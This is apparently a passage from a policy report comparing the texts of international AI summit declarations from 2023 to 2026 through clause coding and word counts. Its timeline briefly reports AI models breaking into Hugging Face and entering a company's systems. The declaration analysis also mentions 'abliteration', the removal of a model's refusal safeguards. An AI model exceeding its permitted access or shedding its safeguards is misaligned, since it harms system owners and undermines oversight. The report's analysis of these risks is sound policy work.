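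But the argument about priorities addresses only part of the criticism. Ravindran gave the 0.0001% probability as an illustration, not an estimate. Safety also covers accidents and misuse, which matter more as hospitals and public offices come to depend on AI. Data Privacy Brasil wanted a different kind of safety, not less of it. In its slides, it complained that existential risk and autonomous weapons dominated the debate at the expense of discrimination and disinformation. The declaration mentions none of these four issues.

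Governments took note of the charter on AI resources but offered no money or computing power, so they did not give up safety in return for firm promises on access either. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) found no concrete commitments to open-source AI or shared digital resources. They fear that poorer countries will supply data and unpaid work to large companies and get little in return.

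Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in New Delhi. According to Brookings, the report covers practical measures such as tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards that apply once a model reaches a set threshold. Governments did not mention the report, which the summit series had started, in their declaration.

By June 2026, when the interview came out, AI models could find and exploit software flaws on their own. Ravindran called this unexpected and urged India to use such models quickly to repair its own software. Companies in two countries controlled the most capable models, so India would first have to get access.

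## The G7 statements and the Paris declaration of November 2026

The G7 is the closest this comparison comes to a controlled experiment, because its seven members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) stayed the same throughout the period while the presidency rotated each year. If hosts decide what a text is about, the G7's language on AI should change with the presidency. However, the members' governments also changed during the period, including that of the United States in January 2025.

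### From Hiroshima to Kananaskis

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an article on the American law and security site Lawfare, traces the G7's language on AI from 2016 to 2025. The table adds the 2026 summit.

| Summit | Risks named | Opportunities named | What leaders or ministers offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, Japan, 2023 | Biological threats, poor cybersecurity, models that copy themselves | The "opportunities" of generative AI in general | A voluntary code of conduct for developers |
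| Apulia, Italy, 2024 | Risks to workers | Adoption at work, tourism | An action plan for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" at work |
| Kananaskis, Canada, 2025 | Strain on power grids, exclusion from the technology | Prosperity, adoption, new markets | A roadmap for small businesses, help with AI's energy needs |
| Evian, France, 2026 | Effects on financial stability and jobs | Productivity, rapid deployment | An assessment by finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts |

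The Hiroshima code, which the G7 issued in October 2023, covers the dangers of AI in more detail than the other texts. It asks developers to test their models for biological threats and the ability to replicate themselves, to invest in safety research and to respect intellectual property. It asks much less of governments. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" promises AI companies had already made to the White House. Much of the content was therefore American, although Japan held the G7 presidency that year.

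In 2024 Italy invited Pope Francis to the leaders' summit, where he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. His speech was part of the summit's agenda and did not bind anyone. The ministers' documents that year covered both benefits and risks, and even a paper on AI in tourism included several pages on risks.

The word "safety" does not appear in the leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity from Kananaskis. Kraus found that leaders were mainly concerned about AI's effects on power grids and "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution". They did not mention deepfake fraud or biological threats. Neither of their main concerns counts as safety under this report's coding rules, because data centres strain grids even when they work as intended, and excluded countries suffer from a lack of AI. On opportunity, leaders promised to speed up adoption, meet AI's demand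 for energy and help small businesses "move from uncertainty to opportunity".

Kraus describes this as a return to the enthusiasm of the G7's first AI statements, but the Kananaskis statement is more one-sided than those were. At Charlevoix in 2018, leaders promised to encourage industry to deal with "security, safety, gender and other biases and potential misuse", among other problems. In 2019 they warned about risks to privacy and democracy.

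Canada hosted both Charlevoix and Kananaskis, and Donald Trump was the American president at both, so neither the host nor Trump's presence is enough to explain why safety disappeared. Kraus still ranks the second Trump administration first among the causes, ahead of rivalry with China, lobbying by companies and AI's commercial success. That could be right, since by 2025 an American government had far more AI regulation to object to than in 2018. That administration also criticised "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas", a fair description of how it saw texts like the Hiroshima code.

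### What leaders agreed at Evian

AI had one session at the Evian summit, a working lunch on 17 June 2026, the last day. According to the Élysée's *Sommet du G7 d'Évian* (2026), the session was about how to ensure a safe, rapid and effective deployment of AI. This wording covers both safety and opportunity, but it presupposes that deployment should be fast.

*AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) listed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as due to attend, along with the head of one smaller developer from each G7 member other than the United States: Cohere, Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

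*G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that leaders promised in a joint statement to coordinate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. These topics are closer to those of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported, than to anything from Bletchley. Risk returned to the G7's language after a year's absence, but leaders treated it as a matter for finance ministries and promised to study it.

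At the G7 summit in June, the United States was evidently willing to endorse some language on frontier risks. Macron told the closing press conference that the G7 leaders had unanimously adopted the summit's nine statements, according to a transcript published by the G7 Research Group in Toronto.

Leaders also discussed, but did not settle, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to the most advanced American models. This was urgent because the Trump administration had barred non-Americans from two Anthropic models the week before, citing national security. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". European Commission President von der Leyen also spoke of access and adoption, saying in *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa* that "The G7 countries have to win the battle of adoption". When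 a clause mentions "access", coders have to remember that the same models were a security matter for Washington and an opportunity for its allies.

China is outside the G7 and promotes its own proposals at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. At the 2025 conference the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue in July 2026, concludes that the two countries are moving further apart. They are divided partly by venue, since the Americans discussed access to their models with allies in Evian while China hosted its own conference in Shanghai. Both governments had endorsed the New Delhi declaration as recently as February 2026.

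### The Paris declaration, clause by clause

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the annual Paris Peace Forum, Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video to discuss the risks of advanced AI. They included heads of government, researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting was much smaller than the summit Macron hosted in February 2025, which filled the Grand Palais.

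The declaration has 33 clauses in the full text that the Dutch government published on Government.nl. Some promises apply to all signatories and others only to governments ("policy makers") or developers, so the table has a column for who makes each promise.

| Subject | Who | Verb | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure, useful and widely available AI | All | Reaffirm | Safety, opportunity, security |
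| AI as a driver of progress | All | Plain assertion | Opportunity |
| Foundations for safe adoption | All | Our ambition is | Safety, opportunity |
| Opportunities and risks that cross borders | All | Plain assertion | Safety, opportunity |
| Protecting societies while enabling wider use | All | Have a role | Safety, opportunity |
| Protecting citizens while fostering adoption | All | Is our responsibility | Safety, opportunity |
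| Nobody can manage the risks alone | All | Plain assertion | Safety |
| Earlier work, including the Seoul commitments | All | Have laid the groundwork | Safety |
| Consensus on regulation, incident reporting and evaluation | All | Have highlighted | Safety |
| Acting on these priorities | All | Reflects our commitment | None |
| A structure for cooperation | All | Commit | None |
| Common framework for evaluating frontier models | All | Are committed | Safety |
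| Standards and tools, with a focus on misuse and loss of control | All | Would | Safety, security |
| Technical cooperation on evaluation | All | Are committed | Safety |
| Existing testing networks | All | Recognize | Safety |
| Publishing evaluation findings | All | Agree | Safety |
| A public repository | All | Agree | Safety |
| What the repository might hold | All | Could | Safety |
| Responsibility and accountability | All | Affirm | None |
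| Compliance with national safety standards | All | Commit | Safety, opportunity |
| Incentives for safe and secure design | All | Can | Safety, security |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | Recognize the need | Safety, opportunity |
| Disclosing capabilities and known risks | Developers | Commit | Safety |
| Supporting independent evaluation | Developers | Commit, where appropriate | Safety |
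| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | Commit | Safety |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers | Acknowledge | Safety, opportunity |
| Internal risk management | Developers | Recognize the importance | Safety |
| A clear governance structure | Developers | Are committed | None |
| Information sharing and early warning | All | Are committed | Safety |
| Rapid alert systems | All | Is essential | Safety, security |
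| Reporting cyber and AI control incidents | All | Recognize the value | Safety, security |
| Exploring a cooperation mechanism | All | Recognize the value | Safety |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Commit | Safety |

Safety applies to 28 of the 33 clauses (85%) in the November 2026 declaration, opportunity to nine (27%) and security to five (15%). Safety applied to 73% of clauses at Bletchley, 26% in Paris in February 2025 and none in New Delhi. A strict coder could exclude from the safety count six clauses that only concern how signatories cooperate on tests or publish them. This would lower safety's share to 67%, so it is more cautious to rank the November 2026 declaration level with Bletchley than above it.

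Twelve clauses in the Paris declaration use one of the strongest verbs, such as "commit" or "agree". The New Delhi signatories used such language once. In the Seoul ministers' statement, every "are committed" came under innovation or inclusivity. The Paris declaration instead covers opportunity mostly in its opening paragraphs and uses the firm verbs later, in the passages on testing and control.

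The signatories name misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and dangers from growing autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers also acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The text does not use the word "catastrophic", which governments used at Bletchley, or mention bias, disinformation, jobs or energy, although France had given considerable attention to three of those four 21 months earlier.

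Despite the title, no clause is about armed forces. "Security" here mostly means defence against cyberattack.

The list of earlier work that the signatories credit includes the Hiroshima process, the companies' Seoul commitments, the Evian lunch and a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, but leaves out Bletchley, New Delhi and France's own summit of 2025.

### Testing models and switching them off

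The first of the three main commitments is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared standards and tools. The framework does not yet exist. Signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a public repository. Whoever runs an evaluation will presumably decide which findings are sensitive. The signatories also mention a network of government testing bodies, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it dropped "safety" from its name.

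The declaration is inconsistent on independent assessment. All signatories first commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, together with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Two paragraphs later, developers qualify their own support for such evaluation twice, the second time with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already admits outside testers on its own terms could read this as requiring no change. The commitment to strict compliance is also only as demanding as the national standards, so it requires nothing of companies where authorities have not set or recognised any.

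The shutdown clause is firmer. Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including for models still in training or used only by their own staff. This goes further than the Seoul commitments, which covered risks during training only "as appropriate".

The commitment has two gaps. The words "within their control" exclude copies of an open model that other people have downloaded, a problem that a Bletchley roundtable had warned about. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, release open models. Developers also promise to have the mechanism without saying when they would use it, whereas the companies' Seoul commitments included a condition for holding a model back.

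### Incidents and whistleblowers

Signatories are "committed" to information sharing, reporting and early warning, and call rapid alert systems "essential". They use weaker language for the details, where they "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and warning signs of serious harm. Companies could report to governments and to other companies, and governments could report to one another. The signatories propose only to explore whether any new mechanism "would help", and they do not require anyone to report a particular incident to a particular body.

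Governments commit to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". Governments can easily set up a channel, but protecting whistleblowers from dismissal or a lawsuit generally requires a law. Developers, as the employers who could dismiss them, only recognise the importance of internal reporting lines that protect their researchers.

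Governments also recognise a need for laws that make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Their reasons are the interests of the people harmed and "legal certainty" for AI companies.

### Who signed, and why the counts differ

| | 9 November, Canadian list | 10 November, Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
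| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) explains most of the difference between the two lists, because it describes the text as open to new endorsements and "being updated". It does not explain why Sakana AI is missing from the later list. The company may have withdrawn, or the omission may be an error. Press reports followed the first list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still listed six countries and ten companies about nine hours after Government.nl had posted nine countries and nine companies.

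On 10 November France also launched a charter on children and AI, the Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026). The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that dozens of countries signed a children's declaration, presumably the same text. A report of "dozens" of countries signing a French AI safety declaration that week therefore does not refer to the declaration on frontier models.

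The wording also varies slightly between the published copies. In the Élysée and Dutch copies, signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian Prime Minister's copy omits "verification". The Canadian page went up roughly an hour before the French one, so someone may have added the word that day. The rest of the text was probably ready in advance, even though it reports on "today's discussions".

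The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta are also missing from the list of signatories. Their absence does not prove that they refused to sign, since only about 50 people took part. Google's absence is more suggestive of refusal, because Google DeepMind was the only one of the nine developers expected at the Evian lunch that was not on the first list in November.

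Four of the G7's seven members had signed the Paris declaration by 10 November. Germany and Italy had not, although a company from each country had. The EU, South Korea and India had not signed either.

Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration of February 2025 but signed the November 2026 declaration, which covers cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, even though the United States did not. This makes Britain's earlier complaint about national security somewhat more believable, but its endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is still hard to reconcile with that complaint.

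### No deadlines and no shared limits

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, Stanciuc reports. The declaration sets no common limits on risk and no dates for the evaluation framework, the repository or the whistleblower channels. It also does not revive the Seoul ministers' plan to work on thresholds for severe risk.

Macron gave a more generous account on the day, announcing "commitments from everyone" on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) repeated the claim that participants backed all three. This overstates the agreement, because Bessent took part but the United States did not sign, and on alerts the signatories mostly recognised the value of doing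 more.

The critics are right about the text, but a deadline alone would not have solved the problem. Mistral AI still had no safety framework ten months after the Seoul deadline. To their credit, the signatories wrote that the new framework would build on existing ones, some of which are already law in the EU and California. As a small group, they also had less reason to weaken their promises than the 90 or so endorsers in New Delhi. But the signatories did not name a body to check what they do or set a date to meet again.

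## What word counts across the declarations show

Commentators often use word counts to summarise how the summits have changed. CEPA's *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety* (2026), for example, points out that the Bletchley text repeats "risk" and "safety", while the New Delhi declaration uses neither. That is correct, and it is the simplest evidence of a change. Longer counts are less reliable because the result depends on which documents and words are counted.

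### The table that starts at 82

Sunil Abraham, an Indian technology policy specialist, has published one of the most detailed counts. His page about the New Delhi summit, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, has a table of twelve groups of keywords at four summits. "Safety" or "safe" appears 82 times for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, six for Paris and not at all for New Delhi. The table below gives six of the twelve rows. The numbers in brackets are counts from a single declaration per summit, which for Seoul is the leaders' declaration.

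| Keywords | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, safe | 82 (15) | 38 (12) | 6 (6) | 0 (0) |
| Risk, risks | 57 (18) | 26 (4) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Frontier | 44 (8) | 15 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Words beginning "open" | 8 (1) | 7 (0) | 4 (4) | 0 (1) |
| Inclusion, inclusive | 14 (6) | 3 (2) | 7 (4) | 0 (0) |
| Rights | 6 (3) | 1 (1) | 4 (4) | 0 (0) |

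Abraham's table lists 82 uses of "safe" and "safety" for Bletchley, but the 1,135-word Bletchley Declaration has only 15. The other 67 must come from other documents, perhaps the chair's summary or the statement on safety testing. Abraham describes the table as covering "major outcome documents", but the declaration is the only Bletchley document on the page, and the text below the table attributes the emphasis on safety and risk to it.

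The Seoul column is odder, because only some of its counts match the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement combined. Together these texts contain "risk" 26 times, "frontier" 15 times and, if the ministers' heading "Safety" is included, "safe" or "safety" 38 times, all as in the table. Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the texts mention rights five times, where the table has one, and contain no word beginning with "open", where the table has seven. Abraham's page also lists the leaders' annex and the companies' commitments as Seoul documents, but not the ministers' statement. Different rows may therefore cover different documents.

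This affects the ratios Abraham calculates. Abraham gives Seoul 5.43 references to safety for each reference to openness (38 divided by 7), but the three government texts from Seoul contain only one word beginning with "open", the "openness" in the annex. Abraham also reports that references to safety fell by 84.2% between Seoul and Paris, from 38 to six. Between the Seoul leaders' declaration and the Paris statement, they fell by half, from 12 to six. Much of the larger fall comes from comparing several documents with one.

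The Paris column is mostly right and clearly covers only the statement. The New Delhi column is right about safety and risk but wrong about openness, because the declaration recommends "open-source AI applications" where appropriate. OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, also noted the reference in its *AI Impact Summit 2026 AI Openness Report* (2026). Abraham praises the declaration's "explicit embrace of open AI resources", which is hard to reconcile with the zero in the table.

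The choice of keywords also biases the count towards showing a decline. The New Delhi declaration scores above zero in only two of the twelve rows, security and sovereignty, and no row covers its main subjects. The words "access" and "adoption" each appear in it six times, and neither appears in the Bletchley declaration.

### One declaration per summit

A fairer comparison takes one declaration from each summit and allows for its length. The texts are *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the Seoul leaders' declaration as published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the 2025 Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the New Delhi declaration from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, and the November 2026 Paris declaration on Government.nl. The counting rules are as follows:

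- Count the body of the text, without its title, headings, footnotes or signatories.
- Treat a hyphenated compound as one word in the total, but search each of its parts. "Risk-based" therefore counts as a use of "risk", "pro-innovation" as a use of "innovation" and "fail-safe" as a use of "safe".
- Group close relatives. "Safety" includes "safe" but not "safeguard", "security" includes "secure" and "cybersecurity", "innovation" includes "innovative", and "inclusion" includes "inclusive" and "inclusivity" but not "including".
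- Count a word even when it is part of a name, such as "AI Safety Summit".

Each cell gives the number of uses, then the number per 1,000 words in brackets.

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | 1,135 | 682 | 796 | 891 | 877 |
| Safety | 15 (13.2) | 12 (17.6) | 6 (7.5) | 0 | 7 (8.0) |
| Risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 | 13 (14.8) |
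| Security | 2 (1.8) | 2 (2.9) | 2 (2.5) | 3 (3.4) | 5 (5.7) |
| Innovation | 2 (1.8) | 5 (7.3) | 3 (3.8) | 4 (4.5) | 3 (3.4) |
| Inclusion | 6 (5.3) | 5 (7.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 | 0 |
| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 10 (11.2) | 0 |

For example, the Bletchley Declaration contains "safety" 12 times and "safe" three times:

15 ÷ 1,135 × 1,000 = 13.2 per 1,000 words

One more use of a word in the Seoul declaration would raise that word's rate there by about 1.5, so small differences between columns mean little.

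The leaders in Seoul used "safe" and "safety" more densely than the governments at Bletchley did, although the count in Abraham's table fell by more than half. Most of the Seoul uses add very little meaning. Five of the 12 are in the summit's slogan of safety, innovation and inclusivity, or its adjective forms. Four are in the names of the Bletchley summit, the companies' commitments, the annex and a UN resolution. One of the remaining three is in the stock phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

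The two Paris texts give a stronger reason not to rely on counts of the word "safety". They use it at almost the same rate (7.5 and 8.0), but 26% of the clauses in the first and 85% of those in the second concern safety under the coding rules. In November 2026 the signatories mostly wrote about safety in more specific terms, such as "misuse", "loss of control" and mechanisms to "shut down" a model. They referred to evaluation or evaluators nine times, compared with twice at Bletchley.

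"Risk" is a better guide. Its rate falls from Bletchley to Seoul to Paris to New Delhi, then returns almost to the Bletchley level in the November 2026 text. The safety shares from the clause coding follow the same order if a strict coder codes that last text. This makes sense because drafters can attach "safe" to almost any noun as praise, while a clause containing "risk" usually concerns something that might go wrong. Five texts are too few to show that the pattern would hold for the next declaration.

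"Innovation" would be a poor measure of opportunity. The word's rate in the New Delhi declaration is only slightly higher than in the 2025 Paris declaration, and its rate is highest in the Seoul declaration because of the slogan. The disappearance of "inclusion" in 2026 is clearer, but that year's two declarations may have omitted the word for different reasons. American objections may explain its absence from the New Delhi text. They explain less about the Paris declaration that November, since the United States did not sign it and it covered a narrower subject.

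The New Delhi declaration uses "voluntary" ten times, mainly to describe the working groups' products. None of the five declarations is binding, so the repetition makes no legal difference, but it suggests that someone in the negotiations wanted to emphasize the point.

### Diplo's account of the same change

Diplo compared the language of the first three summits soon after Paris. CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good* names Jovan Kurbalija as the author. The version published by eTrade for all says that "safety" and "risk" dominated Bletchley and Seoul, while Paris emphasised "innovation", "governance" and the "public good".

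This is true of Bletchley, but for Seoul it depends on the document. The ministers' statement contains "risk" 22 times and "innovation" seven times, while the leaders' declaration contains "risk" four times and "innovation" five times.

Kurbalija's claim about Paris does not fit the declaration's wording well. The signatories used "governance" five times, but the Seoul leaders had used it six times in a shorter text. "Public good" appears only in the phrase "digital public goods". The signatories preferred "public interest", which they used five times, including three in "public interest AI". Kurbalija's general point, that attention moved from risk to other matters, is still sound, but the near-absence of "risk" supports it better than the words Kurbalija chose for Paris.

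### The verbs attached to safety

A frequency table counts "we commit to safety testing" and "we note the importance of safety testing" equally, so the next table sorts the safety clauses by the ladder of verbs. It includes only clauses that say what the signatories themselves do, such as commit or note. It excludes plain statements, such as "AI also poses significant risks", and clauses with "could" or "would".

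| Verbs | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit, agree, resolve, will | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Reaffirm, will keep | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Support, encourage, call for, strive, advocate | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affirm, recognise, acknowledge, welcome, commend, underline | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Note | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 17 |

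"Affirm" is on the fourth row because signatories who affirm that something is urgent accept a principle without promising to act. Moving it up one row would make the Bletchley Declaration look firmer, since five of its six fourth-row clauses use "affirm".

Measured by the strength of the verbs attached to "safety", the fall came earlier than the word count suggests. The Seoul leaders' declaration has the highest rate of "safety" of the five texts, but the leaders used none of the strongest verbs with it, choosing "support", "welcome" and "advocate" instead. The Paris signatories of 2025 said less about safety and were about as cautious.

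More than half of the verbs attached to safety in the November 2026 declaration are in the strongest category. But counting verbs doesn't show who made each promise. Of the ten strong clauses, governments made one, on whistleblowers, developers made three, on disclosure, evaluation and shutdown, and all the signatories made the other six. The count also ignores qualifiers, such as those in the promise on evaluation.

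### What a count misses

Negation is the most obvious problem with word counts. A search of the New Delhi declaration for "binding" finds three uses, all in "non-binding". "Risk" can also weaken a safety promise, as in the developers' phrase "proportionate to the risk".

Word counts also include irrelevant uses. One of Bletchley's two uses of "security" concerns food. Of the five in the November 2026 declaration, one is in the name of the UN Security Council and another describes the "secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers. The Seoul ministers wrote about "social safety nets". A search for "open" within words would also find the ministers' "propensity" and "propensities".

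In a word count, a change of vocabulary can look like a change of subject. A count of "safety" shows the New Delhi declaration's switch from "safe" to "secure" as a complete loss of safety language, while a count that treated "safe", "secure" and "trusted" as equivalents would show very little loss. Neither count is satisfactory, because the signatories kept a passage about trustworthy AI but named no harm to prevent.

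Even an accurate quotation can mislead if it cuts the sentence short. CEPA quotes the New Delhi declaration as mentioning that "potential security aspects remain important". The declaration makes the weaker statement that "deepening our understanding" of those aspects "remains important".

Phrases carried over from older texts also inflate the counts. The Seoul ministers used "safe, secure and trustworthy" five times, but the phrase was already in the G7's and GPAI's texts and in the title of the UN resolution that the leaders had welcomed the day before. Diplomats repeat such phrases partly because every government has already approved them, so repetition is poor evidence of fresh concern. Dropping a phrase may be better evidence of a change in their concerns, since somebody usually has to ask for its removal.

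### Larger collections of documents

Five declarations are a very small sample. Several researchers have studied much larger ones, and although none of their studies is about the summit series, they help show what is unusual about it.

In *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, Qiu and Cheng (2026) studied 47 documents that set rules or principles for AI, most of them non-binding. They started from a catalogue by Global Partners Digital, a British non-profit, and added important texts released up to 2024. They used AntConc, a text-analysis program, to find words that are unusually common in the documents compared with a large sample of American English, then read those words in context.

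Safety ranked first among the ten groups of principles, ahead of human-centred AI and fairness. "Security" appears in 38 of the documents and "safety" in 36. The word most strongly associated with "safety" is "function", mainly in technical standards, while for "security" it is "national". This difference supports coding safety and security separately.

Safety's first-place ranking is less reliable. Qiu and Cheng combined nine words (safe, safety, secure, security, protect, protection, prevent, prevention and integrity), which together appear 2,410 times. "Protection" in these documents mostly concerns data, privacy and consumers. Groups with more words also tend to score higher. A narrower definition of safety, limited to harm from accidents, misuse and loss of control, could well have ranked lower.

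Qiu and Cheng also found that the nouns "protection" and "prevention" are far more common than the verbs "protect" and "prevent". They argue that nouns make a contested task sound like a settled fact and leave the duties vague. In the 2025 Paris summit statement, signatories used "protection" twice and never used "protect". In November 2026 they used the verb four times and never used the noun. The later text is also firmer by the verb ladder, which fits the argument. Six words are too few to prove it, but the idea is worth testing on more declarations.

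The study cannot show how the summits changed, because its documents stop in 2024 and it analyses them together rather than year by year. Qiu and Cheng think safety has become more prominent since earlier surveys of AI principles, but those surveys used different documents and methods.

A language model could in principle read every declaration and sort its contents, which would avoid the problem of fixed keywords. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), researchers at Japan's AI Safety Institute, tested part of this task in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*. They compared the research agenda of Britain's AI institute with nine other policy documents under 15 headings, such as safety testing, data quality and international cooperation. For each heading, five language models summarised each document's content and scored the similarity of each pair from 0 (mostly different)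 to 5 (nearly identical).

The scores depended heavily on the model. Three human experts also scored two of the nine pairs. The models differed from the experts by between one and two points on average, and two points separate "limited overlap" from "largely aligned". The experts agreed with one another much more closely, though their scores were three points apart on a few headings.

The real error could be larger, because the test skipped the hardest step, which is extracting the relevant passages and assigning them to headings. Another model had already done this, and nobody checked its output. But the five models were modest open-weight ones, and the best models of late 2026 might do much better. Semitsu and colleagues recommend using several models and having people review the results.

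Their headings would also fit the summits poorly. They come from a map of "activities on AI safety" based partly on the Seoul Declaration, and they include access to AI, education and "realizing opportunities". Under these headings, the New Delhi declaration would appear to be full of AI safety activities. A better model would not fix this, because the problem is in the categories.

The largest of the three studies, *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), is from Cambridge and covers 327 documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states), 72 from APEC (a forum of Pacific economies) and 71 from the G20. The researchers used language models for the first coding, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They counted a theme as important to a forum if it came up at least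 eight times.

Ten themes passed this test in all four forums, including the digital economy, education and skills, work, gender equality and climate, but safety was not among them. Cybersecurity and security passed in three, as did AI ethics, which may include some of what other researchers would call safety. The threshold of eight is easier to reach with 99 documents than with 71, and press releases often repeat the declarations they announce.

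Even so, the result helps in judging New Delhi, whose agenda of skills, access and economic development matches how many governments had been writing about AI for years in other forums. The documents in the Cambridge study all date from before the New Delhi summit. That agenda looks like a departure when the comparison starts at Bletchley, but measured against those documents, Bletchley was the unusual meeting. Turobov and colleagues did not code any of the summit declarations, however, so their study cannot show whether governments brought these priorities to New Delhi or India chose them.

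## Whether host, co-organiser or capability events predict the shifts

India may have chosen the growth agenda of February 2026, or it may have given other governments what they already wanted. The same doubt applies to every summit. The three explanations for a summit's subject lead to different expectations:

- If the host decides, a text should reflect what the host's government wanted beforehand, and two summits with the same host should be alike unless that government has changed its mind.
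- If the co-organiser matters, the text should also move towards the partner's priorities, most visibly where they differ from the host's.
- If capability events matter, texts should change after a striking release or incident, whoever is hosting.

The host explanation needs evidence of what the host wanted beforehand. Without that evidence it fits any text, because one can always say that the host must have wanted what the text says.

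Two other causes could produce the same patterns. The US government changed in January 2025, and the texts may reflect the US position. A text may also depend on who signs it, since nine like-minded governments can probably agree on more than ninety governments can.

### How a host shapes an agenda

Velasco and colleagues' Oxford paper on the summit series gives the fullest account of the host's power. A host first chooses the scope, and the paper describes three. Bletchley covered the safety of the most advanced models, Seoul added those models' benefits, and France planned for Paris to cover general subjects such as work and culture.

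A summit's scope affects its guest list. A summit on frontier models needs the companies that build them and a limited number of governments, while one on work and culture has no obvious limit on attendance. Britain invited 28 participants, counting the EU as one, and France expected more than 90 countries. When more governments attend, more of them have to accept the summit's text.

The host also makes the final decision on what the summit produces, and without a permanent secretariat, nobody is responsible for putting unfinished work back on the agenda. That is how the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds could lapse in Paris.

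The paper is well informed. Henry de Zoete, one of its main co-authors, led the British government's work on Bletchley and was one of its lead negotiators for Seoul, and organisers of earlier summits attended a workshop for the paper. These people also had reasons to like Bletchley's agenda, and the paper recommends that the series keep advanced AI as its core. The paper came out before the Paris summit, so its remark that each summit's focus followed the host's priorities rests on two finished summits and the plans for a third.

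### Which events could have affected which texts

An event can affect a text only while negotiators can still change it. The table lists the main events and public warnings alongside the texts that were still open to change at the time.

| Date | Event or warning | First texts it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | G7 code, Bletchley and GPAI declarations of late 2023 |
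| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; an open letter calls for a pause in training more powerful models | The same |
| May 2023 | AI researchers and company heads sign a statement on the risk of extinction | The same |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model | Paris statement, between the drafts of 14 and 21 January |
| May 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make weapons | G7 statement from Kananaskis, New Delhi declaration |
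| By June 2026 | Models can find and exploit software flaws on their own | G7 statements from Evian |
| 9–13 July 2026 | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Paris declaration of November 2026 |
| Summer 2026 | Versions of Anthropic's Claude enter a company's systems | The same |

The events of early 2023 came before Sunak decided to hold a summit, so they could have affected its subject as well as its text. Kraus writes that the world "woke up" to AI in those months. By then 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, and in May the head of OpenAI testified to Congress.

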